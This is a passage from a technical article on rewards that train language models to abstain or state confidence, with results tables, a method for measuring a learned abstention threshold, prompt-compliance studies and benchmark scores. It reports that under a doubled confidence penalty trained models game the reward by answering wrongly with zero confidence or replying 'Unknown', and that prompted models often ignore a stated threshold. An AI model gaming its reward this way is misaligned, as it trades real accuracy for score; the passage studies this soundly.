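|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the confidence penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
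| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the confidence penalty is doubled, an honest attempt earns q(2q − 1) on average, which is negative below q = 0.5. The model does better on such questions by answering wrongly with a confidence of zero. Accuracy fell accordingly, by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, DeepMath.

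Among the safe rewards, the choice of w(t) determines whether slight overconfidence or equal underconfidence is penalized more. If low thresholds get most of the weight, underconfidence is penalized more. The Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, weights all thresholds equally and penalizes overconfidence more. The trained models mostly followed this order, with more overconfidence when low thresholds got more of the weight. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies were malformed.

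Leaning towards underconfidence could suit users who need high thresholds. But with Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath, the hybrid got only 33% of the easy questions right, compared with 51% for RLCR. RLCR is the safer default, as long as the trainer leaves out the division. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the division made the forecasts overconfident.

### Measuring the learned threshold

A trainer can find the threshold a model has learned by checking how its abstentions vary with its success rate.

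1. Take questions that the model did not see in training. Instruct the trained model to answer every one, and sample many answers to each. The share of right answers estimates q.
2. Sort the questions into bands by this estimate, for example from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7.
3. Put the same questions to the model again, this time allowing abstention as in training, and record the abstention rate in each band.
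4. Plot the abstention rate against the success rate. The learned threshold is about where the curve crosses 50%.
5. Compare it with λ/(1 + λ). Resample the questions to see how far the crossing could move by chance.

The success rate, q, has to come from the trained model's answers when it is forced to answer every question, not from the starting model's answers or from those the trained model chose to give. With 16 samples per question, the standard error of q is up to 0.125, and with 64 it is up to about 0.06. Wei and colleagues drew 256 samples per question to find questions that a model never got right, but this identifies only questions with a success rate near zero.

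Sampling each question only a few times can also put questions in the wrong band. If a question has a success rate of 0.5, eight samples will include six or more right answers 14% of the time. The question would then be placed in a high band, where abstaining on it would look like a mistake. Estimating each band's success rate only from a second set of samples removes this bias.

The shape of the curve helps identify the fault. A steep curve that crosses at 0.6 when the intended threshold is 0.75 suggests that the model can estimate its own success rate but learned the wrong rule. A flat curve suggests that the model cannot distinguish questions that are hard for it from those that are easy, or has not learned to act on the difference. If the curve still moves between checkpoints, training has not settled.

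A score is useful alongside the plot. A model that knew every q exactly would earn max(0, (1 + λ)q − λ) on each question, and the average of this over all questions is the best attainable score. Always abstaining scores 0. The trained model's position between the two shows how much its errors lower its score.

### A matched run

If the learned threshold is wrong, a second training run that changes only the advantage formula can show whether the formula is the cause. The starting model, questions, reward, group size and filter should stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* compares formulas this way, keeping the loss and all other settings identical.

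Removing the division also changes the size of the updates, so a run without it might abstain less simply because it has learned less. The trainer can adjust the learning rate until both runs move away from the starting model at a similar speed, or compare checkpoints that have moved equally far. Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints this way for their results on variety. Each formula also needs several random seeds, since single runs can differ from each other by more than the effect being measured.

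The trainer should choose a penalty at which the formulas give different thresholds. With a penalty of 3 and groups of eight, the intended threshold is 0.75, but the division lowers the learned threshold to between 0.50 and about 0.67, according to the enumeration used earlier. The two runs should therefore differ most on questions with a success rate between about 0.5 and 0.75. Ordinary test sets may contain few of these questions, so the trainer should select them deliberately.

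At a penalty of 1, the single-question thresholds agree, so a difference between the two runs would suggest an effect of the weight that the division gives to easy and hard questions, or of training instability. To measure the effect of the reward, the trainer can add a third run with the same formula and a penalty of 0.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether stating the threshold in the prompt makes this training unnecessary, using 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below t.

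At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule requires more abstention as t rises, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate with that line (−0.8 points) and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

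A constant 91% would be reasonable if the models had correctly estimated that almost all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon checked this by asking each model whether its own answer was true and correcting that estimate against known results. Using the corrected estimates at t = 0.5, the models would have answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Poor self-knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour, although some of the models seemed to rely on their own judgement over the probability in the prompt.

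Applying the corrected estimate outside the model guarantees that the system answers fewer questions as t rises, but the estimate does not always work on different kinds of questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to questions about less popular subjects, the system did worse at t = 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

Moon also trained one model to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. After training at four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, but it was still sensitive to wording. Anyone measuring a learned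 threshold should therefore repeat the test with a few harmless changes to the prompt.

How the grader counts abstentions matters too. In Moon's tests with the basic prompt, a language model classified 20% of replies as abstentions. More than a third of those did not state the abstention in their first sentence, so a simple text search would have missed them.

### Public benchmarks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had some internal sign that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to act on it. These tests show whether a model detects a faulty question, but they can't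 locate the model's threshold for answering, because success rates don't vary across questions that have no answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) comes closer, since it asks factual questions that do have answers and penalises wrong guesses. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

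Models with similar scores can have very different error rates. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, so its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. That means it gives a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon does so for only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. Fable would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty were larger.
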